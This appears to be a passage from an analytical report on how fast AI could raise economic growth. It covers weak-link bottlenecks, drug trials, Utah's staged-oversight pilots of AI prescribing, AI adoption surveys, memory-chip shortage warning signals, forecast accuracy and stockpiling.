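The doubling time would be under five months if only the robot had to be copied, but the factory and its suppliers make up most of the cost. Raising the robot's price from $30,000 to $60,000 therefore lengthens the doubling time by less than two months. Consuming half of the output instead of reinvesting it has a much larger effect, raising the doubling time to about 2.6 years.

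In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for a whole economy, using official American tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Growth would be slower at first. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time.

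The next limit would be whichever step still needed people, which on current evidence would be assembling and repairing robot hands. Binder replies that a few such steps wouldn't matter for a long time. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If output doubled every 1.5 years, that would take more than six years, and by then AI might have automated the last task too.

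Sceptics can answer that many of those workers couldn't do the remaining job. If only a quarter of them could assemble robot hands or calibrate force sensors, growth would stop at nearly sixfold, after a little under four years. Sceptics can also argue, as Binder does, that hardware isn't what holds robots back, because simple grippers can do a lot under intelligent control and factories could redesign their work around them. Tesla's trouble with hands suggests that hardware does limit robots that have to work like people, but it is much weaker evidence that hardware would limit a factory built for machines.

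The arithmetic is sound if AI can run every step, whether or not the robots look human. It is little help in predicting the next two or three years, when people will still assemble the robots' hands and a new robot factory may have to wait as long as a data centre for a gas turbine or a transformer.

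## Institutions and the steps AI does not speed up

A factory run entirely by robots would still need permits, customers and someone to hold responsible for accidents. AI can speed up some steps a great deal and leave others as slow as before. Economists have a simple model of how much output grows in that case.

### Weak links

Tasks are complements when doing more of one helps little without more of the others. A hospital with instant diagnoses still needs nurses and beds. The elasticity of substitution between such tasks is below one, so the slowest tasks, or weak links, have the most influence on output.

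Take ten equally important tasks that each produce one unit at first. If the elasticity is one half, total output is the harmonic mean of the ten:

output = 10 ÷ (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀)
at the start: 10 ÷ 10 = 1
five tasks infinitely productive: 10 ÷ 5 = 2
nine tasks infinitely productive: 10 ÷ 1 = 10

An infinitely productive task adds zero to the sum in brackets, so it no longer limits output. Automating the first five tasks only doubles output, and automating the next four then multiplies it by five, so most of the gain comes near the end.

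Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a model of this type to AI in work published in 2019. They concluded that bottlenecks could hold back growth, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built on that model and fitted it to American data. Their formula for the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive is:

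gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of costs that goes on the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity. The result depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity | Half of tasks automated | 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times the output | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 1,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all the thinking work people do at a third of the economy. At their elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 18%.

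These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If the workers from five automated tasks could all move to the other five, each remaining task would have twice the staff and output would quadruple instead of doubling. With nine tasks automated, output would rise 100-fold. Binder's reply about robot factories relies on workers moving this way.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth do let workers move, and also let automation speed up research. In one version, machines keep improving at each task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes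 infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the tasks.

The fast version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is a poor guide to the next few years. The slow version assumes that AI will automate tasks at roughly the pace of earlier machines, which is the point in dispute. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation sooner. The historical data are also weaker than they look, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

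The elasticity is uncertain too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Substitution between tasks isn't quite the same thing, but if the top of that range applied to tasks, weak links would be much less of an obstacle. Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that a one-time gain can produce very fast growth while it lasts. A tenfold rise in output over ten years is growth of 26% a year.

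The model is most useful for identifying which step limits the speed of a process. If AI does nine of ten steps instantly, the whole process still takes as long as the tenth.

### From drug candidate to medicine

Drug development has several slow steps, and companies have measured them well. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage typically takes and how many candidates survive it:

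| Stage | Time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that works and improving it | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase 2: first evidence that the drug works | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Phase 3: proof in a large group of patients | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |

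Developing a drug takes 13.5 years in total, and about 12% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach patients. These figures are old, but the stages of development are the same today.

AI has so far saved the most time at the first stage of drug development. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to choose biological targets and design molecules, took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. It first tested the drug, rentosertib, in people in late 2021, and three years later it announced results from a phase 2 trial of 71 patients. That is close to the usual pace for trials.

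Using the Eli Lilly figures, the saving works out as follows:

discovery in 1.5 years instead of 4.5: 10.5 years in total, 22% less
instant discovery: 9 years in total, 33% less

The trials take long because companies have to find suitable patients, treat them and wait. If doctors need to know how patients are doing after a year, the answer takes a year, however good the AI is. The phases also run one after another, so that few people take a drug before researchers know whether it is safe. AI can help find patients and write the paperwork, but it can't make a disease progress faster.

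Regulators can speed up their own part. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced vouchers that aim to cut its review of some priority drugs from about a year to one or two months. That would save less than one of the 13.5 years.

Better drug candidates may help more than faster discovery. If the chance of success in phase 2 rose from 34% to 50%, about 17 of every 100 drugs that entered trials would reach patients instead of 12. Early evidence that AI finds better candidates is mixed. Jayatunga and colleagues calculated in 2024 that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% succeeded in phase 2. The phase 2 sample was so small that 40% is hard to distinguish from the usual 34%.

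The COVID-19 vaccines suggest that biology accounts for only part of the delay. The first vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies overlapped the trial phases and built factories before they had results, and governments carried much of the financial risk. The virus was also spreading so fast that trials quickly recorded enough infections to show whether the vaccines worked. Trials for a slow disease don't have that advantage, but companies could still overlap phases and prepare trials sooner if someone paid for the failures.

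### Licences, liability, purchasing and reorganisation

In many professions, the law allows only licensed people to do certain work. Suppose a doctor spends ten minutes on a prescription renewal, and AI cuts this to two minutes of checking. One doctor can then handle five times as many renewals, but a better model won't raise that number while the doctor still has to spend two minutes checking each one.

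Liability has a similar effect. Courts and insurers know how to deal with a doctor's mistake, but when software makes one, the patient, hospital and developer may disagree about who should pay. A cautious hospital therefore keeps a doctor in charge even where the law doesn't require it.

Purchasing adds more delay. Public bodies buy through tenders and yearly budgets, and large companies check new software for security and privacy. If the process takes 18 months, the buyer gets an outdated model unless the contract allows upgrades.

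Reorganising work can take the longest. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but many owners used one big motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. The large productivity gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines.

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. It found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). People who join such a programme are probably keener on new tools than the average owner, so the 15% may be high for small businesses in general.

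### Utah loosens a rule in stages

Some institutions are removing constraints deliberately. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue new acne prescriptions in Utah. State law normally requires a licensed prescriber, but Utah's AI office can suspend a rule for a limited trial if the industry's regulator agrees.

Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The AI scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), oversight has three stages:

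1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them weekly.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company can move on only after it has treated enough patients and its AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and never missed a case that it should have refused. The AI must refuse minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, among others. After a serious injury, every prescription goes back to advance review.

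Utah relaxed the licensing rule but kept liability in place. Each prescription carries a physician's name, patients can still sue, and the company needs either insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or enough money to cover them itself. These conditions make the trial safer, but they also require a physician to accept responsibility for prescriptions that nobody checked in advance, and some physicians may refuse.

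An earlier trial caused more conflict. Utah had allowed another company, Doctronic, to renew existing prescriptions with AI. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. The state refused to suspend the trial because physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

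The state later changed the terms. Doctronic at first needed 250 renewals in total before it could apply for lighter review, and now needs 250 within each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Nolla met the board before its own trial began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews. The objections took time to settle, but they improved the rules.

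### How much people and companies use AI

By late 2026, 25% of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks, so one employee who drafts advertisements with a chatbot can be enough for a business to count.

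Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used to produce goods or services. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* shows that the new wording raised the measured share of firms using AI from about 10% to 17% almost at once, so comparisons across that date are misleading.

The figure also weights all firms equally, regardless of size. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Most firms that used AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business.

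The polling company Gallup asks employees instead. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*), up from 50% and 13% in the first quarter, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*. In the first-quarter survey, only about one in ten employees at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work was done there.

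In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. This is higher than the Census Bureau's share of businesses using AI at all, partly because McKinsey surveys many more large companies. McKinsey's question also counts a tiny effect the same as a huge one and relies on managers' own estimates.

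Another survey, by the National Bureau of Economic Research, covered executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. Of these, 89% saw no effect of AI on productivity between 2023 and 2025, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. On average they expected a gain of 1.4% over the following three years.

All these surveys suggest that AI use is common but usually shallow. But they don't measure how much the heaviest users do with it. Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly since 2023 while the share of employees using AI has risen slowly, so a fairly small group of customers must be spending much more than before. If those customers change their industries, the effects could be large before most businesses have adopted AI at all.

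### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its capabilities improve. They hold this view even though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative. They announced a research organisation, STABL, to study these human and organisational bottlenecks.

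They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and with people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. In drug testing, for example, they accept that clinical trials are the bottleneck, then ask how regulators and companies could make testing faster, such as by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

Slow organisations don't have to change if new ones can replace them, but replacement also takes time. A company built around AI has no old departments to reorganise and can take customers from companies that do. This is already plausible in software and online services. However, a newcomer that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year still needs between five and six years to reach half.

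Newcomers also can't bypass the law. A new drug company has to run the same trials as an old one. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, so the app might attract many patients quickly. But Nolla still had to wait for Utah's permission, which doesn't apply in any other state.

AI can already help with much of the work of reorganising a company, including documenting how it operates, connecting old computer systems, writing new procedures and training staff. The harder part is deciding who loses a job, a budget or authority, and managers can delay those decisions however good the plan is. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence wouldn't make it possible to run a bureaucracy without people.

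Kapoor and colleagues add that AI does much better on tasks whose answers are easy to check than on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Redesigning a company is also open-ended, and the results may take years to judge. This evidence could soon be out of date, since AI has repeatedly improved faster than most forecasters expected.

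The surveys support Kapoor and colleagues for the whole economy up to 2026. The replies to them are strongest in industries where a newcomer needs no licence and customers can switch easily, and they will get stronger as AI takes over more jobs entirely. Medicine, construction and government will probably change later, because competitors there can't skip the slow steps.

### Delayed benefits and missing checks

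When an institution moves more slowly than the technology, people wait longer for the benefits. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, each year of unnecessary delay means 10,000 people die who could have been saved. Investors in data centres can also lose money if customers take longer than expected to find profitable uses for AI, even if the models work well.

The opposite failure is to remove a check because it is slow. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the maker of thalidomide for more safety data while the company pressed for approval. The delay looked like needless bureaucracy until doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had already allowed it.

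Small trials can give false confidence here. Suppose an AI prescribing system seriously harms one patient in 1,000. The chance of seeing no such case among Nolla's first 500 patients would be:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

This matters little for acne creams, which mostly cause redness and peeling, but it would matter a lot for heart drugs. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, makes the related objection that even a routine renewal can need individual judgement, which automated renewals may lack, because the patient's condition may have changed or a blood test may be overdue.

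A check can also stay in place but become too weak. If Nolla's system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month in its final stage, physicians would have to review only 100 of them. A mistake that affected one prescription in 1,000 would happen about once a month, and the reviewers would see it about once every ten months.

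## Early warning signs, and how well shortages have been forecast

Six months' warning of a memory shortage gives a company time to sign a supply contract, stock up or redesign a product to use less memory, though not to build a fab. Companies, analysts and governments therefore watch for early signs of trouble. Many of these signs appear late, and some look much the same before a glut as before a lasting shortage.

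### What different signals detect

There are four main kinds of signal:

- Tightness: buyers already find an input hard to get. Lead times and order books grow, spot prices rise above contract prices, and buyers pay in advance.
- Exposure: losing a supplier would do great damage, whether or not that is likely. A few suppliers dominate the market, or a few buyers already take nearly all the supply.
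- Mismatch: one part of the chain has outgrown another. Chips sit uninstalled, or developers withdraw projects from the interconnection queue.
- Intent: a government may be preparing to cut off supply. It introduces licensing rules or increases military activity.

Measures of exposure, such as the HHI or RAND's vulnerability score for power equipment, change too slowly to show when a shortage will start.

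The table lists the main public signals. The alarm levels are rough judgements, because there have been too few shortages to test exact thresholds. The timing given for memory prices comes from the publication dates in TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), and Epoch AI publishes the buyers' shares.

| Kind | Signal | Where to find it | Delay | Alarming if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness | Contract prices | TrendForce, monthly | Days | Rises beat the forecast two quarters in a row |
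| Tightness | Spot prices | Market trackers, daily | A day | They stay well above contract prices for new products as well as old ones |
| Tightness | Order books and lead times | Suppliers' results, consultancies' surveys | 1–3 months | Orders exceed output for more than a year |
| Tightness | Prepayments | Suppliers' and buyers' results | 1–2 months | Buyers pay deposits for several years' supply or offer to buy a supplier's machines |
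| Exposure | Largest buyers' share of supply | Epoch AI, by quarter | At least 4 months | The share is above 90% and rising |
| Exposure | Supplier concentration | US Geological Survey, yearly, for minerals | About a year | One country dominates and buyers hold little stock |
| Mismatch | Unsold chips | Chip designers' accounts | 1–2 months | Stocks grow faster than sales for two quarters |
| Mismatch | Withdrawals from grid queues | PJM, ERCOT and other operators | Weeks to months | Projects that have customers and finance withdraw |
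| Intent | Licensing rules | US Federal Register, China's Commerce Ministry | None, but some rules apply at once | A dominant supplier country starts requiring licences |
| Intent | Military activity near Taiwan | Taiwan's defence ministry, daily | A day | China starts inspecting or turning back cargo ships |

Prepayments deserve more weight than ordinary orders because a buyer who cancels can lose the deposit. Micron's 26 multi-year agreements include $32 billion in financial commitments from customers, mostly cash deposits, according to Thomas in *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028*. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory. But a deposit shows only that the buyer expects demand, and Nvidia could be wrong about how many chips its customers will want.

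Stocks of unsold chips are harder to interpret. At the end of 2025 Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200 accelerators, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia probably meant to sell them in China once Washington allowed it, but such a stock could be mistaken for a sign of weak demand or a lack of places to install chips. The most direct measure of mismatch is the number of chips that customers have received but not yet switched on, which companies don't normally publish.

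Signs that a government intends to restrict supply can come early. China began requiring export licences for gallium 16 months before it banned sales to the United States. Chinese chip companies had much less time before the American HBM controls took effect at the end of December 2024, but they used it to stock up. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Samsung shipped them about 7 million HBM stacks that month. Military activity produces more false alarms. China has held several large exercises around Taiwan since 2022, and none has turned into a blockade.

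### Which signal moved first in the memory shortage

On 29 October 2025, SK Hynix said that its HBM, other DRAM and NAND flash were all "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Epoch AI had already reported in 2024 that HBM was nearly sold out until 2026. Now ordinary memory was nearly sold out too, so the date of the announcement is a reasonable one for the start of the general shortage.

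Contract prices for most DRAM products had begun rising in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* (2025). Counting back from the announcement gives this order:

big designers' share of HBM jumps: January–March 2025, 7–10 months earlier
contract prices start to rise: April–June 2025, 4–7 months earlier
spot prices start to rise sharply: May 2025, 5–6 months earlier

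The designers' share moved first, about a quarter before contract prices. But Epoch AI didn't publish the figures until May 2026, so outsiders couldn't have used them as a warning.

Part of the jump also came from the export controls that shut out Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' purchases, out of the whole market, show how much this mattered:

October–December 2024: $4.85 billion of $7.5 billion ≈ 65%
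January–March 2025: $5.56 billion of $6.5 billion ≈ 85%
the same quarter if others had still bought $2.65 billion: 5.56 ÷ 8.21 ≈ 68%

The four designers bought only about 15% more. The last line exaggerates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies had been stockpiling in December. The share is about 77% if other buyers' spending is taken from the quarter before the stockpiling, so the Chinese companies' departure still explains somewhat less than half of the jump. The share reached 97% by the last quarter of 2025, when it did reflect a severe shortage.

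### Why analysts discounted the price rises

Prices were the earliest public signal, but two causes that looked temporary could also explain them. Manufacturers were phasing out DDR4, the older generation of standard memory, and buyers were rushing to stock up. In July 2025, TrendForce's *Transition between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025) forecast that contract prices of consumer DDR4 would rise by 40–45% in the third quarter, while those of server memory would rise by only 3–8%. PC makers were also stockpiling memory ahead of possible American tariffs.

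The signals then weakened. On 30 July, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) warned of rising inventories of server memory and a possible fall in prices. Two weeks later, TrendForce reported that the spot market was calm. On 10 September it still expected prices to fall in the first half of 2026, though by less than before. Falling inventories were a better clue. TrendForce reported that the major suppliers' inventories were shrinking by 24 September because American cloud companies were buying so much.

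On the day of SK Hynix's announcement, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast and described a "structural supply shortage". The actual figure comes from TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026):

earlier forecast for October–December 2025: 8–13%
forecast on 29 October: 18–23%
actual rise: 45–50%

TrendForce had said it would probably have to raise the forecast again, but even a month into the quarter it expected less than half of the actual rise. Other analysts, quoted that day in Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025), were also cautious and spoke of a shortage as something that might still happen.

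A buyer that acted on the October announcement could still have bought before a large price rise, if it could find a seller. The contract price of a common DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 that month to $48 by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

Prices can also mislead later in a shortage. In October 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that price growth had slowed sharply while manufacturers were restricting shipments. Industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. UDN reported that TrendForce, by contrast, expected total shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts could be right if manufacturers are sending more memory to customers with long-term contracts and less to everyone else. The price ceilings in those contracts also hold down the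 average contract price, which makes it a weaker measure of scarcity than it was in 2025.

### When orders overstate demand

When buyers expect a shortage, they order more than they need. In 1997 Hau Lee and colleagues at Stanford described this as one cause of the "bullwhip effect", in which orders vary more the further a supplier is from the final customer.

Suppose buyers need 100 units and suppliers can make 80. Each supplier fills the same percentage of every order, so buyers inflate their orders to get what they need:

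orders of 100: 80% filled, so buyers order 100 ÷ 0.80 = 125
orders of 125: 64% filled, so buyers order 100 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 156
orders of 156: 51% filled, so buyers order 100 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 195

Orders are now 2.4 times what suppliers can make, although real demand is only 1.25 times what they can make. If new factories raise supply to 100, enough to meet real demand, buyers cancel their extra orders and total orders fall by about half, even though nobody is using less.

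This happened after the pandemic. The shortage was real. A US Commerce Department survey published in January 2022 found that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. But some buyers were also hoarding, as Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2021.

Waits for chips were longest just as much of the shortage was turning into a glut. The average wait peaked at about 27 weeks in the spring of 2022, roughly twice the normal level, according to the brokerage Susquehanna. By then PC and phone sales were already falling. Memory prices collapsed later that year, and Micron's revenue dropped from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in the next. The average combined two very different markets, since carmakers, which use older kinds of chip, still ran short into 2023.

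Duplicate requests inflate grid queues in the same way. If data-centre developers in Texas withdrew as often as power-plant developers do, only about 40 of ERCOT's 143.5 gigawatts of requests would remain. Data-centre developers may withdraw at a different rate, but evidence from Ohio suggests that many of their requests aren't serious. After the utility AEP required developers to commit to paying for most of the power they requested, requests there fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

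### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Some researchers hope to detect an approaching collapse from how a system handles small shocks. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues set out the theory in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). Near a tipping point, the forces that normally bring a system back into balance weaken, so it takes longer to recover. A simple version is:

distance from normal next week = a × distance this week + new shocks

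a = 0.5: after four weeks, 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of a shock remains
a = 0.9: after four weeks, 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% remains

As *a* approaches 1, each week's value also becomes more like the last, and the swings get larger. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake and found such changes more than a year before its food web finished shifting.

The evidence outside ecology is weaker. In 2016, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found that prices became more variable before stock market crashes but didn't recover more slowly. There is little evidence from supply chains, and there are good reasons to doubt that the method would work there. A missile strike on a gas plant comes from outside the system, so the supply chain's recovery doesn't have to slow down beforehand. The data are also limited. Epoch AI's series on HBM has eight quarterly values, far too few to measure a change in recovery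 speed.

Slow recovery can still be useful as a sign that spare capacity is running out. Take a factory that loses a week of production and uses its spare capacity to catch up:

running at 80% of capacity: 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 weeks to catch up
running at 95% of capacity: 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 weeks

The second factory is more vulnerable to the next shock, but it isn't necessarily close to a tipping point.

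### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four limits: power, chip production, training data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips.

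It is too early to score the main forecast, but some of the assumptions behind it are testable:

| Forecast or assumption in 2024 | Situation by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Production of AI chips grows 30–100% a year | About 60% a year | Right so far |
| TSMC's packaging capacity grows 60% a year through 2026 | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 | Slightly low |
| Power limits growth before chips do | Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, chips in 2026 | Mixed so far |
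| Companies can build gas plants in under two years | The average wait for a turbine alone was almost five years in 2025 | Much too optimistic |
| Large transformers take up to two years | Two to three years, or up to four for the largest | Too optimistic |

The 60% for chip production comes from dividing the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power sold by the 1.6-fold yearly improvement per chip.

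Epoch AI also identified packaging and HBM as the main obstacles to making more AI chips, and expected the supply of both to grow at similar rates. That supply forecast was roughly right for 2025, but HBM still became much scarcer than packaging because the memory on Nvidia's leading chips rose from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 288 on the B300.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which they wrote with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They thought AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and gave bottlenecks in data or energy as examples of what might slow it. This describes the uncertainty fairly, but almost any outcome would fit it, so it can't be scored as a forecast and gives a company little help in deciding what to order.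 In February, the month the report came out, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would almost double in a single quarter.

### Predictions that power would run short

In early 2024 Elon Musk predicted that by 2025 there wouldn't be enough electricity to run all the AI chips. He was partly right. Power was a common constraint in 2025, but AI compute kept growing fast.

In November 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that a lack of power would constrain the operations of 40% of existing AI data centres by 2027. The prediction will be hard to score, because "constrained" could mean anything from running slightly below capacity to standing empty. ERCOT's forecast of a shortfall in the summer of 2028 is more useful because it is for a specific region and season.

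### Most forecasters expected too little from AI

Forecasts of AI progress itself have mostly been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

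Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.

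These forecasts of capabilities and revenue matter for shortages because suppliers decide how much to build based on the demand they expect. A memory maker that relied on superforecasters' revenue forecasts would have built too little. TrendForce's forecasts of memory prices in late 2025 were also too low.

Forecasts don't always err in that direction. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

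### Disagreement about 2028

Forecasters now disagree about when the memory shortage will end. On 18 November 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that memory would be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Nine days later TrendForce forecast that contract prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028.

In TrendForce's pessimistic case, server makers cut their purchases, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and DRAM prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. This would happen if many of today's orders were duplicates or went into warehouses. Chinese cloud companies have already reduced their orders for server memory, but North American ones have taken most of that supply.

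Memory makers and their customers both have reasons to slant what they say about the shortage. Jason Chen, chief executive of the PC maker Acer, said earlier this year that memory makers exaggerate the shortage to protect their profits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, but Acer would benefit from cheaper memory. TrendForce is more independent, but its forecasts change quickly. On 6 November it expected price rises to speed up in early 2027, TechRadar reports, and by the end of the month it expected them to slow. Its dates for 2027 and 2028 could easily be wrong by several quarters.

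### What governments monitor

Each year, the US Geological Survey publishes figures on minerals and NERC assesses the reliability of the North American grid. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a monthly Global Supply Chain Pressure Index, which combines shipping costs with manufacturers' reports of delivery times. The index covers manufacturing in general, so a shortage of one kind of chip may hardly affect it.

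The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 set up a system for spotting semiconductor shortages, but the European Commission can compel companies to hand over information only after EU governments have declared a crisis. The American survey of 2022 was voluntary, and its results came out about a year after carmakers began stopping production.

These systems mostly miss private information about orders and stocks. Finding duplicate orders requires comparing several suppliers' order books, which the suppliers keep secret from one another. Agencies also tend to watch one industry each. A utility knows when a data centre will get its power and a chip designer knows when it will deliver the chips, but no public system seems to compare the two dates.

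## Ways of managing choke points

A warning helps only if someone can still act on it, and the right action depends on the failure mode. A stockpile of gallium would keep a chipmaker supplied during an export ban, but it would not shorten a five-year wait for turbines. The times in this table are rough judgements based on lead times along the supply chain.

| Failure mode | Remedy | When it starts to help | Main weakness |
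|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-down | Paying suppliers to expand | 1–5 years | Overcapacity if demand falls |
| Slow-down | Flexible demand and faster grid connection | Months to 2 years | Data centres have to keep their promises |
| Sudden loss | Stockpile | At once, if full | It runs out |
| Sudden loss, leverage | Second source | 2–10 years | It usually costs more |
| Crowding out | Rationing | Days to weeks | Someone still goes without |
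| Stranded investment | Deposits, building in stages | From the next project | It moves some of the loss to others |

### Stockpiles

The best inputs to store are cheap, durable and vital, and gallium is all three. The world produced about 900,000 kilograms of it in 2025, and American importers paid an average of $580 per kilogram, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a summary from the US Geological Survey. A year's supply of gallium costs far less than a year's supply of HBM, here taken from Micron's estimate of the 2025 market:

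gallium: 900,000 kg × $580 ≈ $0.5 billion
HBM: $35 billion, or 67 times as much

HBM would also lose value in storage. A dollar buys about 30% more AI computing each year. If memory became outdated at the same rate, the stock would lose about 23% of its value (1 − 1/1.3), or $8 billion, in the first year. Nobody could have built such a stock in 2026 without taking memory from companies that needed it immediately.

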